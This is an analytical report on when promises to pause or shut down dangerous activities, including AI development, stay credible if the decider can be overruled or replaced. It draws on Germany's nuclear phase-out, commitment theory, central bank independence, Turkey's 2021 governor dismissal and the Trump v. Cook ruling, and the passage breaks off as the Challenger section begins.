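# Credibility of pause and shutdown commitments when the decider can be replaced

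## When a promise to stop can be believed

Organisations that run dangerous activities sometimes promise to halt them if they become too dangerous. A government may promise to close its nuclear plants, or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may promise to pause the training or release of a model. The person who must give the order to stop usually answers to other people, who can cancel the order, appoint someone else or rewrite the rule. How far outsiders should trust the promise depends on what those other people would do and what they would lose by doing it.

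Germany promised to end nuclear power, reversed the decision and then promised it again, all within about ten years. The coalition that took office after the 1998 election wanted a phase-out. In June 2001 it agreed with the power companies on how much more electricity each reactor could generate, equal to about 32 years of operation per plant, according to *Operating times and electricity volumes of German nuclear power plants*, a chronology from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety. The agreement became law in April 2002. The 2009 change of government ended the phase-out, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. In December 2010 the new coalition under Angela Merkel added 8 years to the life of the older reactors and 14 to the younger ones. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened three months later, and by August 2011 the same coalition had cancelled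 the extra years and set a closing date for every plant. Eight reactors shut at once. The last three ran until 15 April 2023, three and a half months past their date, because parliament had changed the law again during a shortage of Russian gas.

The government that passed Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out law lost office, and a later government used its majority to amend the law legally. In 2011, by contrast, Merkel reversed her own decision, made a few months earlier, to extend the reactors' lives. BMWK (2021), the German economics ministry, attributed the 2011 exit to a "broad consensus". That consensus is probably one reason the exit outlasted her, since it made any successor likely to keep it.

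Chancellor Friedrich Merz regrets Germany's nuclear phase-out, and World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'* reports that his energy minister agrees. Their party went into the 2025 election with plans to restart some of the closed plants. In 2010, a government with similar views extended the plants' licences. In March 2026, Merz instead called the phase-out "irreversible", as Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026) reported. By then the plants were being demolished, and the utility RWE had blown up the two 160-metre cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025.

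Whether the closures are "irreversible" is disputed. Former managers of several German plants wrote to the government in June 2026 that the recently closed reactors could run again. The study behind their letter, which a pro-nuclear association helped prepare, identified up to 14 candidates (World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026)). Their optimism about cost should be discounted because they are advocates. But the study also recommends a quick decision because dismantling keeps adding damage. So even by the advocates' account, the price of a restart rises as demolition continues, whereas a parliamentary majority is always enough to repeal a statute. It is hard to tell from Germany how much demolition alone binds the government, because Chancellor Merz also lacks that majority. He would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which he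 refuses to work (DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026)).

Spain may be about to repeat Germany's experience of 2010. At the end of November 2026, Spanish voters ended Pedro Sánchez's eight-year tenure and gave a decisive victory to conservative parties that favour nuclear power. His government had planned to close reactors that supplied roughly a fifth of the country's electricity. Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) adds that the election "by no means hinged on energy". A promise to stop can fall with the government that made it, even when voters are mainly concerned with something else, such as rents.

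A *stop* is a temporary pause or permanent shutdown of an activity because of danger. The *decider* is the person or body with authority to order it. The *principals* are those who can overrule or replace the decider or change the rule. In the German case they are voters, and elsewhere they are owners, investors, superiors, governments, or staff acting together. A decider may have *formal authority*, the legal right to decide, without *real authority*, actual control over what happens. A *credible commitment* is a promise that others have reason to believe the promiser will keep once keeping it means giving something up.

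### Commitment and time inconsistency

*An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of commitment and later became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling wrote that the essence of the tactic is a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". His main example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, which is more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can see this.

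Schelling pointed out a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the seller can find the third person and offer a small sum for the buyer's release. He concluded that most contractual commitments only "shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". Appointing a decider does much the same to a promise to stop. Anyone who wants the activity to continue goes to the principals to contest the decider's order, instead of pressing the organisation to break its promise.

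Schelling also described an agent whom a board of directors has authorised to pay up to $16,000 for a house. The agent's position is strong if the directors cannot meet again for several months and the seller knows it. The delay matters because the directors too would rather pay $17,000 than lose a house worth $20,000, and they would change the instruction if they could meet that evening. The time lock on a bank vault, which Schelling also mentioned, works in the same way because people cannot open it on demand. For weaker barriers he borrowed the journalist Walter Lippmann's image of a jewellery shop's plate-glass window, which anyone can break, but not without an uproar. Most of the legal protection that deciders have is of this weaker kind, since it can be overridden, but not without an uproar.

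Schelling argued that a promise needs backing whenever the other side doesn't control the final act. A company benefits from being liable to lawsuits because others can then rely on its word. A pledge to stop lacks that support if nobody can sue over it. Where no promise will do, the parties can change the object itself. Schelling wrote that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. The demolition of the towers at Gundremmingen is a similar case, though RWE was clearing a site, not trying to bind a future chancellor.

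Someone who sincerely promised to stop can later want to be released from the promise, even without bad faith or a change of mind. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They called a policy *consistent* if, in every period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later policy will be chosen the same way. They showed that the consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan chosen at the outset. In their simplest example, society would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, and nobody would if the government were sure to refuse flood protection. But once the houses are there, building dams is the better choice, and people who foresee this build the houses.

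The algebra for two periods is short. Let S be the social objective, x₁ and x₂ what people do in periods one and two, and p₂ the policy of period two. A policymaker who chooses p₂ when period two arrives takes x₁ as given. The best advance plan also counts the effect of p₂ on x₁ through people's expectations, which adds one term to the condition for a maximum:

(∂x₁/∂p₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

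The two policies are the same only if this term is zero, which happens when early behaviour does not respond to expected policy or when the response does not affect S. Otherwise there is *time inconsistency*, meaning that the plan that was best for its author when announced is no longer best for its author when it is time to act.

Suppose a developer of AI models announces that it will halt at some threshold of danger. Legislators hold off, cautious researchers join, and customers feel safe. These responses correspond to x₁ in Kydland and Prescott's model. By the time a model reaches the threshold, the developer already has these benefits, and only the losses from halting lie ahead. Kydland and Prescott argued that a policymaker who carries on at that point is not short-sighted, since such a person may weigh the whole future correctly. The problem is that no mechanism makes later policymakers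 consider how their choice affects earlier expectations.

Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone notices a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. Congress, for example, might pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. They made an exception for emergencies, but people who want to lift a stop will often be able to point to one, as the German parliament could in December 2022. An *escape clause*, which releases the promiser in stated conditions such as a rival going ahead without safeguards, raises a similar difficulty. Schelling advised leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because any loophole the other side can see weakens the commitment. Still, a clause that narrowly covers the cases in which nobody would have kept the promise anyway may make the rest of the promise easier to believe.

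Another remedy is to hand the decision to an independent official who does not feel the temptation, as many countries have done with their central banks. But the principals still feel it, and they can often dismiss the official.

### Four ways to defeat a stop

Principals who want the activity to continue can overrule the decider but leave them in post. They can replace the decider with someone who will restart the work. They can change the rule so that the stop is no longer due or the decider no longer has the power to order it. Or they can bypass the stop, as when owners sell the plant to a buyer the promise does not bind, or staff leave to do the same work elsewhere.

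In practice these routes can be combined, as when German voters replaced the decider in 2009 and the new decider amended the rule in 2010. An AI developer's *responsible scaling policy*, its published rules on which safeguards it will have in place at each level of model capability, can be amended by whoever has the right to revise it. Some companies' governing documents include a *supermajority override*, which lets a large majority of shareholders end the special powers of a body that guards the company's mission. An amendment need not look like a retreat. Schelling (1980), in the book version of his essay, observed that a negotiator who has to give way needs an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original commitment under which no breach has occurred.

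A stop is therefore only as secure as the easiest of the four routes to undoing it. A board that makes its safety officer very hard to dismiss but leaves the safety rule open to revision by an ordinary vote has done little to protect the stop.

### What removal costs, and how long a stop can last

The following model and its figures were invented for this report as an illustration. If the activity stops, the principals lose C in revenue and competitive position. They also gain h, because stopping may avert an accident or preserve their reputation. If they remove the decider, the successor restarts the activity with probability q. The *removal cost*, K, is everything the principals lose by overruling or replacing the decider, including through legal barriers, delay, staff departures and damage to their reputation.

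If the principals leave the decider alone, they bear the net cost of the stop, C − h. If they remove the decider, they escape that cost with probability q but pay K for certain. They therefore remove the decider if

q(C − h) > K

Suppose C is 10, h is 2 and q is 0.8, with money in billions of dollars. The principals then gain 0.8 × (10 − 2) = 6.4 by removing the decider. If removal costs 4, the stop fails. If removal costs 7, the stop holds, even though the principals dislike it just as much.

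A stop usually has a length, and its cost grows week by week. Writing c for the weekly cost and t for the announced number of weeks, C becomes ct, and the stop survives as long as q(ct − h) does not exceed K. Solving for t gives the longest announced stop that the principals will tolerate:

t = (K/q + h)/c

At a weekly cost of 0.5 and a removal cost of 4, the longest stop that can be believed is (5 + 2)/0.5, or 14 weeks. The stop that cost 10 failed because, at 20 weeks, it was over this limit.

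| Removal cost K | Chance q that the successor restarts | Gain from removal when C = 10 | Does the 20-week stop hold? | Longest stop that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.4 | No | 14 weeks |
| 7 | 0.8 | 6.4 | Yes | 21.5 weeks |
| 4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | Yes | 24 weeks |

In the bottom row, the decider is no harder to dismiss, but the principals expect that a successor would probably keep the stop too. This expectation protects the stop more than raising the removal cost from 4 to 7 does. The German consensus of 2011 plausibly worked this way. Germany holds elections whether or not anyone is angry about reactors, so the removal cost was close to zero, and the nuclear exit survived because successors were unlikely to reverse it.

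Dismantling the plant adds a cost of restarting, D, which the principals pay only if the successor restarts, so the gain from removing the decider falls to q(C − h − D). At the original figures, with K at 4, any D of 3 or more is enough for the 20-week stop to hold. Once D exceeds C − h, nobody gains from a restart even if removing the decider is free, and the stop no longer depends on a brave decider or a loyal successor. The drawback is that the plant will have been dismantled even if the danger turns out to have been imaginary.

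The model treats the principals as one body with one opinion, although shareholders and staff may disagree, and it keeps h fixed however long the stop lasts. h is also the principals' own estimate. A stop that prevents a disaster may be worth a hundred times its cost, but if the principals think the disaster is unlikely and put the figure at 2, then h is 2. A decider who has evidence of the danger may therefore do better to use it to raise their estimate than to defend the post. The cost C is likely to be highest in a *unilateral pause*, in which one developer pauses while its rivals continue, because customers can then go elsewhere.

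A decider might also try to stay under the limit by announcing ten weeks and then another ten. Schelling described the general tactic of acting in small steps so that no single step is large enough to justify the other side's response. It works if principals judge each extension separately, but fails if they notice the pattern and add up the weeks.

### Why frightened deciders leave no trace

So far the decider has been willing to order the stop and wait for the consequences. Most people in such posts would think about the consequences beforehand. Let r be the probability that a stop leads to the decider's removal, B the value the decider places on a stop that holds, and V the value of staying in office. The stop fails only if the principals remove the decider and the successor restarts the activity, which has probability rq. By ordering the stop the decider gains (1 − rq)B on average and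 loses rV on average, so the order comes only if

(1 − rq)B > rV

If q is 0.8, B must be more than about a ninth of V when r is 0.1, about 0.83 times V when r is 0.5, and about 3.2 times V when r is 0.9, where the stop has a 28 per cent chance of holding. The required B rises steeply with r partly because the decider is more likely to lose the post and partly because the stop is less likely to hold. If r and q are both 1, the stop cannot hold, so no value of B is enough. Even a decider who cares nothing for salary or rank then has no reason to order it, unless the dismissal itself would alert the public. V includes pay and whatever good the decider hopes to do by staying. For a subordinate who must keep dealing with the same superiors, as in the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, it also includes their goodwill.

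Deciders who expect to be removed for ordering a stop mostly don't order one, so the stops that historians can count come largely from organisations where stopping was fairly safe. Suppose there are 100 organisations, again invented, in each of which the decider sees a reason to stop. In 60 of them a stop would bring removal with probability 0.9, and a tenth of the deciders there, 6 people, care enough to order one anyway. In the other 40 the probability is 0.1, and 36 deciders order a stop. Historians would count 42 stops and about 9 removals, a rate of 21 per cent, although the average risk across all 100 was 58 per cent and 58 deciders never ordered a stop. A low rate of recorded removals is thus compatible with both secure deciders and frightened ones. Telling them apart requires evidence of stops that somebody considered but did not order, and these seldom leave documents.

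### Dismissal as a way of enforcing the promise

The discussion above assumes that the principals want to escape the promise. Some want it kept, perhaps because their business depends on outsiders believing it, and they can enforce it by dismissing a decider who breaks it. The political scientists McGillivray and Smith (2000) worked out this case for nations and their leaders in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, and held that the theory applies equally to firms.

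The analysis starts from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two nations choose each round whether to cooperate. In the numerical example, each gets 3 if both cooperate (R) and 2 if neither does (P), while a nation that cheats a cooperating partner gets 4 (T) and leaves the partner 1. In the standard account, one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. This threat keeps both nations cooperating only if they value the future enough. The discount factor d, which is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next round, must be at least (T − R)/(T − P), or one half in this example.

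McGillivray and Smith changed the target of the punishment. The other nation refuses to cooperate only while the leader who cheated remains in office, and resumes once the citizens have replaced that leader. The citizens then have a motive to act, and they will do so if the cost of removal satisfies

K ≤ (R − P) × d/(1 − d)

When d is 0.9, citizens will accept a loss of up to 9 to remove the leader. A leader who knows this and values office at V cooperates as long as d is at least (T − R)/(T + V − R). If V is 10, the minimum d falls from one half to one eleventh. Even rather impatient nations can therefore trust each other if the leaders on both sides are this easy to remove.

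K, the barrier to dismissing the decider, is the same quantity as in the model of stops, and here a low value makes the promise believable. High barriers protect a decider who orders an unwelcome stop, but they also protect one who was supposed to order a stop and let the deadline pass. An organisation that wanted to guard against both problems would have to make dismissal hard when the decider has ordered a stop and easy when the decider has failed to order one. It would also need an outsider to judge which had happened, since principals can always give another reason for the dismissal.

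There is little evidence for enforcement by dismissal, because if the threat works, leaders keep their agreements and nobody carries it out. McGillivray and Smith acknowledged this problem and offered only "perhaps one instance", the fall of about 15 percentage points in support for John Major's Conservative government after it took Britain out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992. That fall may have had many other causes, since the government had just suffered a currency crisis.

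McGillivray and Smith's discussion of Jordan raises a further doubt. The Gulf states cut economic ties with the country because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999 they offered support to the new regime, apparently because the leader had changed, since his son changed few policies if any. If outsiders forgive that readily, principals can let a decider break the promise, take the profit, then dismiss the decider and be trusted again. In McGillivray and Smith's numerical example, this benefits the principals whenever removal costs less than T − R, which is 1. They noted that citizens might therefore want their leader to cheat, and might even want to compensate the leader afterwards for the lost job. They answered that other nations would foresee such a bargain and refuse to cooperate. For that answer to apply to a company, its regulators and customers would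 have to foresee the bargain too, and a generous severance agreement is one of the few signs they could look for.

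## Central banks: promises held by officials who can be dismissed

Governments want people to expect low inflation, because workers and firms that expect it settle for smaller rises in wages and prices. Once they have signed those agreements, a government can raise output and employment for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected. This is the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described, and people who see it coming expect high inflation from the start. Many governments have responded by handing monetary policy to a central bank while keeping some power to dismiss its head, which makes central banks a well-studied example of a decider whom the principals can replace.

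### Why a government appoints someone unlike itself

Rogoff (1985) showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* that society can do better by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Economists call such a person a conservative central banker.

The standard model needs only a few symbols. Inflation is π, the inflation people expect is πᵉ, output is y and its normal level is ȳ. Taxes and other distortions hold normal output below what would be best for society, so the government would like output to be higher by an amount k. The weight it puts on output relative to inflation is λ. Whoever sets inflation tries to make this loss as small as possible:

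L = ½π² + ½λ(y − ȳ − k)²

Output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than people expected:

y = ȳ + π − πᵉ

A policymaker who takes expectations as given will choose π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). People can predict this choice, so πᵉ equals π and inflation is λk. The government gets this inflation without raising output above its normal level.

If k is 4 per cent, a government with λ = 0.5 produces inflation of 2 per cent, while a banker with λ = 0.1 produces 0.4 per cent. Output is the same under both. By the government's own measure, the loss falls from 6 to 4.08, so the government gains by appointing a banker whose priorities differ from its own.

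In this simple version, the ideal banker would care only about inflation. Rogoff's full model also contains supply shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil. When these shocks are large, a banker who ignores output lets employment swing too much, so Rogoff concluded that the banker's weight on inflation should be large but finite. The economists Debelle and Fischer raised a similar worry about Germany's Bundesbank, then the model of an independent central bank. It had kept prices stable in the early 1980s and again in 1993–94, but with large losses of output, and they were puzzled that such a credible bank had needed two big recessions.

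### The temptation to take the decision back

Suppose the banker is in place and everyone expects inflation of 0.4 per cent. With those expectations given and its own λ of 0.5, the government's best inflation rate is 0.5 × 4.4/1.5, or about 1.47 per cent. If it dismissed the banker and set that rate itself, output would be a little over 1 per cent above normal, and the government's loss would fall from 4.08 to about 3.23, a gain of about 0.85.

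The appointment therefore works only if dismissal costs the government more than 0.85. In the model of removal in the previous section, this is the case in which the successor is certain to do what the principals want. For a banker who delivers inflation of b, the gain from dismissal is

(λk − b)²/(2(1 + λ))

The lower the inflation the banker promises, the more the government gains by breaking the promise. The formula can be rearranged to give the lowest inflation that people can reasonably expect, given how much the government would lose by dismissing the banker.

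| Cost of dismissing the banker | Lowest inflation people can expect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% |
| 0.25 | 1.13% |
| 0.50 | 0.78% |
| 0.85 | 0.40% |
| 1.33 | 0.00% |

If a government can dismiss its central banker without consequences, the appointment achieves nothing, whatever the banker believes. If dismissal would have moderate consequences for the government, the appointment can make a moderate promise credible. A government that appoints a stricter banker than its dismissal rules can protect will not benefit from that strictness.

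Expectations can also decide whether the banker keeps her job. If people think she will be dismissed, they expect 2 per cent inflation. A banker who stays firm would then set inflation at about 0.55 per cent, which pushes output almost 1.5 per cent below normal and raises the government's gain from dismissing her to about 1.59. For any dismissal cost between 0.85 and 1.59, the same banker under the same law is dismissed if people expect it and stays otherwise.

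### Does delegation only move the problem?

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that economists had solved the problem of inconsistency for the central bank by ignoring it for the government. If nobody can bind themselves completely, neither can the government and the bank together. He wrote that contracts between the two "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. Schelling had made much the same complaint about contractual commitments in general. McCallum also doubted that the problem was as bad as the literature assumed, since a central bank can decline to exploit people's expectations and can respond to recessions without inflating on average. That restraint helps only if the bank's principals show it too.

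Rogoff considered the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" which the government will push aside as soon as the two disagree in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a conference paper from December 1986. He took this view seriously, but argued that delegation can help even if the government can revoke it, provided that revoking it takes time. Surprise inflation is useful only briefly, until people adjust their contracts, and in the United States changing the central bank's charter requires committee hearings and debate.

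But Rogoff pointed out that if the whole legislature wanted to reverse the central bank, nobody would use hearings or the other available means of delay. He thought obstruction arose because surprise inflation moves wealth from creditors to debtors, which always gives one side a reason to stall. On this account, an official's protection depends partly on disagreement among the principals. A decider whose order hurts all of them equally would have the same formal procedural rights, but nobody would invoke them.

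*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Jensen 1997) models the government's choice to keep or replace the central banker. If replacement carries no penalty, delegation adds no credibility, as in the first row of the table. If there is a penalty, outcomes improve. Jensen assumed a penalty that rises with the square of the change, so the first small step away from the original mandate carries almost none. The government always takes that step, and some excess inflation remains however steeply the penalty rises afterward. Protection that starts only with big changes therefore leaves room for a series of small ones. A fixed penalty, such as a public fight over any dismissal, can remove the excess inflation entirely if it is large enough.

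Jensen also finds that making a central banker harder to replace improves on a bad outcome but makes the best policy harder to sustain through reputation. In models of reputation, a government keeps its word because it fears what will happen once people stop believing it. If a well-protected banker would keep inflation fairly low even then, the government has less to fear. *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, a reply to the relocation argument, reaches a more favourable conclusion. It shows that combining this protection from dismissal with suitable incentive schemes makes zero inflation possible in some economies where it was not possible before. Policymakers in these economies care relatively little about the future, so reputation alone is weakest there.

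These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In all of them, delegation is worthless if the government loses nothing by reversing it. They differ on how much such a loss adds to what the government's concern for its reputation would achieve anyway, which depends on how patient the government is and what form the loss takes.

### The official who gives way just enough

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models a banker who anticipates the government's threat, whereas the arithmetic so far assumes she stays firm whether or not she is dismissed. The government can override her, but incurs a finite loss by doing so. In ordinary conditions she sets policy as she likes, because the disagreement is too small to justify an override. After an extreme shock she moves towards what the government wants, just far enough that an override is no longer worthwhile.

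With the same numbers, suppose that overriding the banker imposes a loss of 2 on the government and that expected inflation stays at 0.4 per cent. If a shock lowers output by 2 per cent, the government wants inflation of 2.13 per cent and the banker prefers 0.58. The gap is not quite wide enough to justify an override, so she sets 0.58. If the shock lowers output by 4 per cent, the government wants 2.8 per cent and she prefers 0.76. The government would now override any rate below about 1.17 per cent, so she sets 1.17 and the government does not override her.

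Lohmann regarded this as a good design because it combines credibility in normal times with flexibility in emergencies. The government may therefore prefer to make an override difficult but not practically impossible. Crooked Timber's *Inflation targets and central bank independence* (2011) describes a similar arrangement in Australia, where the government could override the central bank through a declaration in Parliament. No government ever used the power, but it gave both sides a strong incentive to agree.

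The record of such a system would not show how often the official had given way, as with the frightened deciders of the previous section. Lohmann's result is also less comforting for a promise to stop something dangerous than it is for inflation. A central banker can give up half a percentage point and keep most of the benefit. A halt shortened from 20 weeks to 14 may keep some of its value, but very little if the work that makes the activity safe takes 18 weeks. Lohmann's banker yields in the extreme conditions where the principals have most to lose, and for a safety stop those may well be the conditions in which the promise matters.

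### Governors' turnover and inflation

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) compared the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries with how long their governors lasted between 1950 and 1989. Turnover ranged from 0.03 changes of governor a year in Iceland to 0.93 in Argentina, where the average governor stayed for about 13 months. In industrial countries, greater legal independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, inflation had no clear relation to legal independence but was higher where governors changed more often, so the law was a less useful guide there to a central bank's real authority.

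Turnover is also an imperfect measure. Cukierman and his co-authors acknowledged that a governor can last for decades by doing what the government asks, so low turnover need not mean independence. They thought high turnover was more informative, because a governor who expects to leave before the next election is unlikely to resist the people who control the appointment.

Sacking central bank governors may lead to inflation, but inflation may also get governors sacked. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, 2008) used data on governors' terms in 137 countries from 1970 onwards and found that governors were more likely to lose their posts when inflation was high or politics was unstable. Some of the correlation in the older study therefore probably reflects governments dismissing governors who had failed. Those dismissals would be closer to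 enforcing the promise than to escaping it, which is a reason to make dismissal easier, whereas dismissals that let a government escape its promise are a reason to make it harder.

Turnover statistics rarely record why a governor was dismissed, so they cannot easily show whether insecure tenure causes inflation. A country with chronic inflation may also have weak courts, large deficits and short-lived governments, any of which could both shorten a governor's tenure and raise prices. The correlation is good evidence that insecure governors and inflation occur together, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if a country made its governor harder to dismiss and changed nothing else.

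### Turkey, March 2021

The dismissal of Naci Ağbal, governor of Turkey's central bank, is well documented. He took office in November 2020, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed his predecessor. Erdoğan holds that high interest rates cause inflation, the reverse of what most economists think. Ağbal raised the bank's main rate from 10.25 to 15 per cent in his first month and to 17 per cent in December. On Thursday 18 March 2021, with inflation above 15 per cent, he raised it to 19 per cent, twice the increase most analysts had expected.

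Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal by decree in the early hours of Saturday. Ağbal had served less than five months and was the third governor Erdoğan had removed in under two years. Erdoğan replaced him with Şahap Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party who had criticised high interest rates in a newspaper column. When trading resumed on Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent against the dollar and ended the day roughly 8 per cent down.

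Kavcıoğlu kept the rate at 19 per cent for six months and promised to hold it above inflation. In August inflation reached 19.25 per cent. He then began to stress core inflation, which leaves out volatile items such as food and energy and was still below 17 per cent, and in September he cut the rate to 18 per cent. The change of measure gave him an excuse to go back on his promise, like the one Schelling's negotiator needs. By December the rate was 14 per cent. The lira lost about 44 per cent of its value against the dollar over the year, and annual inflation reached 36 per cent in December 2021 and 85 per cent in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere, so the change of governor does not account for all of this, but few other countries had inflation close to Turkey's.

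Erdoğan faced almost no legal barrier to removing Ağbal, and the main consequence for him was the damage to the currency. He had reason to expect that damage, since investors had welcomed Ağbal's rate rises, but he went ahead anyway. The fall in the lira may have delayed the rate cuts by making an immediate reversal too dangerous, but it did not prevent them. Anyone judging the dismissal by the successor's first few decisions would have wrongly concluded that the policy had survived.

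Ağbal's case also illustrates the problem with the statistics. He was dismissed two days after a major attempt to bring inflation down. A table of dismissals and inflation rates would show only that he lost his job while inflation was high, so it would not distinguish him from a governor dismissed for failing to control inflation.

### The president and the Federal Reserve

American law makes dismissal harder. The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove one only "for cause". No president had tried to do so in the bank's 111-year history until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook. A housing official had accused her of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. She denies the accusation. Trump called for her resignation less than 30 minutes after it became public and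 sent the letter of dismissal five days later. Cook sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four in *Trump v. Cook*. It held that courts can review whether the president really has cause to remove a governor, that the threshold for cause is "substantial", and that a governor must first receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the key issue is whether the stated cause implies unfitness for the post or is an effort to obtain a "more congenial" replacement. He added that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext, knowing this would weigh on governors when they decided how to vote. The model of the frightened decider uses the same reasoning.

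The ruling that courts may keep a governor in office during a lawsuit probably matters as much as the definition of cause. Under the government's reading, a court could have awarded Cook back pay years later, after a successor had voted on interest rates in her place.

The protection is still incomplete. The justices did not decide whether the allegations against Cook amount to cause, and a footnote says the president may try again with proper procedure. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) called the decision narrow for this reason. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that Trump set up a "committee of inquiry" in October to hear the allegations. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, the Trump-appointed head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and his choice for labour secretary.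 The two sides then asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

The White House first wanted Cook to appear in early November and later moved the hearing to 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026). On 17 November her lawyer replied that she would not take part, calling the panel a façade for a decision already made. Officials had warned that they might proceed without her and hold her absence against her (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). If Trump dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide what counts as cause.

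So far the law has protected Cook from removal for more than a year. Even removing her would give Trump only one new vote, since twelve people vote on interest rates and five of them come from the regional reserve banks. He has also had lawful ways to influence the Fed without showing cause. Jerome Powell's term as chairman ended in May 2026 and Kevin Warsh took over, though Powell kept his seat as a governor despite Trump's threat to fire him if he stayed (Fortune, 2026). President Andrew Jackson took a more drastic route against the Second Bank of the United States. Private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, whom he could not remove, and in 1832 he instead vetoed the renewal of the bank's charter.

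Most other agencies lost this kind of protection on the same day that Cook kept hers. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices held that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent that dozens of agencies had relied on. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of commissions that issue binding rules, decide cases or sue private parties at will. The Federal Reserve kept its protection because the justices saw it as the successor to the country's first national banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes it as the only exception for now, and notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw a "serious tension" between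 the two decisions.

A federal commission that could order a company to halt a dangerous activity would almost certainly fall under *Slaughter*, because such an order enforces the law against a private party. Congress could not easily avoid this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. Roberts noted that *Cook* does not endorse giving the bank new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

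Congress can still set procedures that a commission must follow. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members, and supermajority votes, which would require the consent of at least one member from the minority party. Both make it harder for a commission to act. If a company needs the commission's permission to proceed, this helps protect a pause or shutdown, since a president who dismisses the objectors may leave too few members to approve anything. But if the activity is lawful until the commission forbids it, these rules make it harder to stop.

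### Where a safety stop differs

Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, now sits on the trust that oversees the AI company Anthropic, and it is natural to hope that what has worked for central banks will also work for promises to stop AI work. Much of the central banks' success depends on statisticians publishing an inflation figure every month. New Zealand went furthest in tying a promise to published inflation figures. Its central bank governor, Don Brash, had a contract that required him to keep inflation between 0 and 2 per cent, so the public could check whether he had kept the promise.

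There is no comparable figure for a disaster that a stop prevented. Suppose that continuing some activity carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. If principals dismiss the official who halted it and restart the activity, they have an 82 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the next ten years. Until one occurs, they will appear to have been right, and the halt will look like a needless expense. Turkish households, by contrast, could see the results of Erdoğan's decision in the shops within a year. A central bank also sets interest rates several times a year and can build a reputation over decades, while an official with the power to halt a dangerous activity may use it only once.

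Delay also protects the two promises differently. If a government needs a year to dismiss its central banker, people may have adjusted their wages and prices by then, so that surprise inflation is no longer worthwhile. A slow dismissal procedure also keeps a safety stop in force while it runs, but the temptation to end the stop does not fade, because each further week adds to the principals' losses.

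Finally, people who hold a currency lose money when a government breaks its promise about inflation, and they can respond by selling it, which is why the lira fell on the first trading day after Ağbal's dismissal. But the people whom a dangerous activity would harm often have nothing to sell in protest, and shares in the company that resumes it may well rise.

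## Challenger, 1986: advice not to launch, reversed in one evening

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. By about 11 p.m., Thiokol's managers had withdrawn the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died. Nobody had lost a job over the advice, and Thiokol gave way before NASA had to override it, as Lohmann's central banker does after an extreme shock.

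Unlike most reversed decisions to stop, this one left a long record. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, quotes testimony from people on both ends of the call.

### Two hours on the telephone

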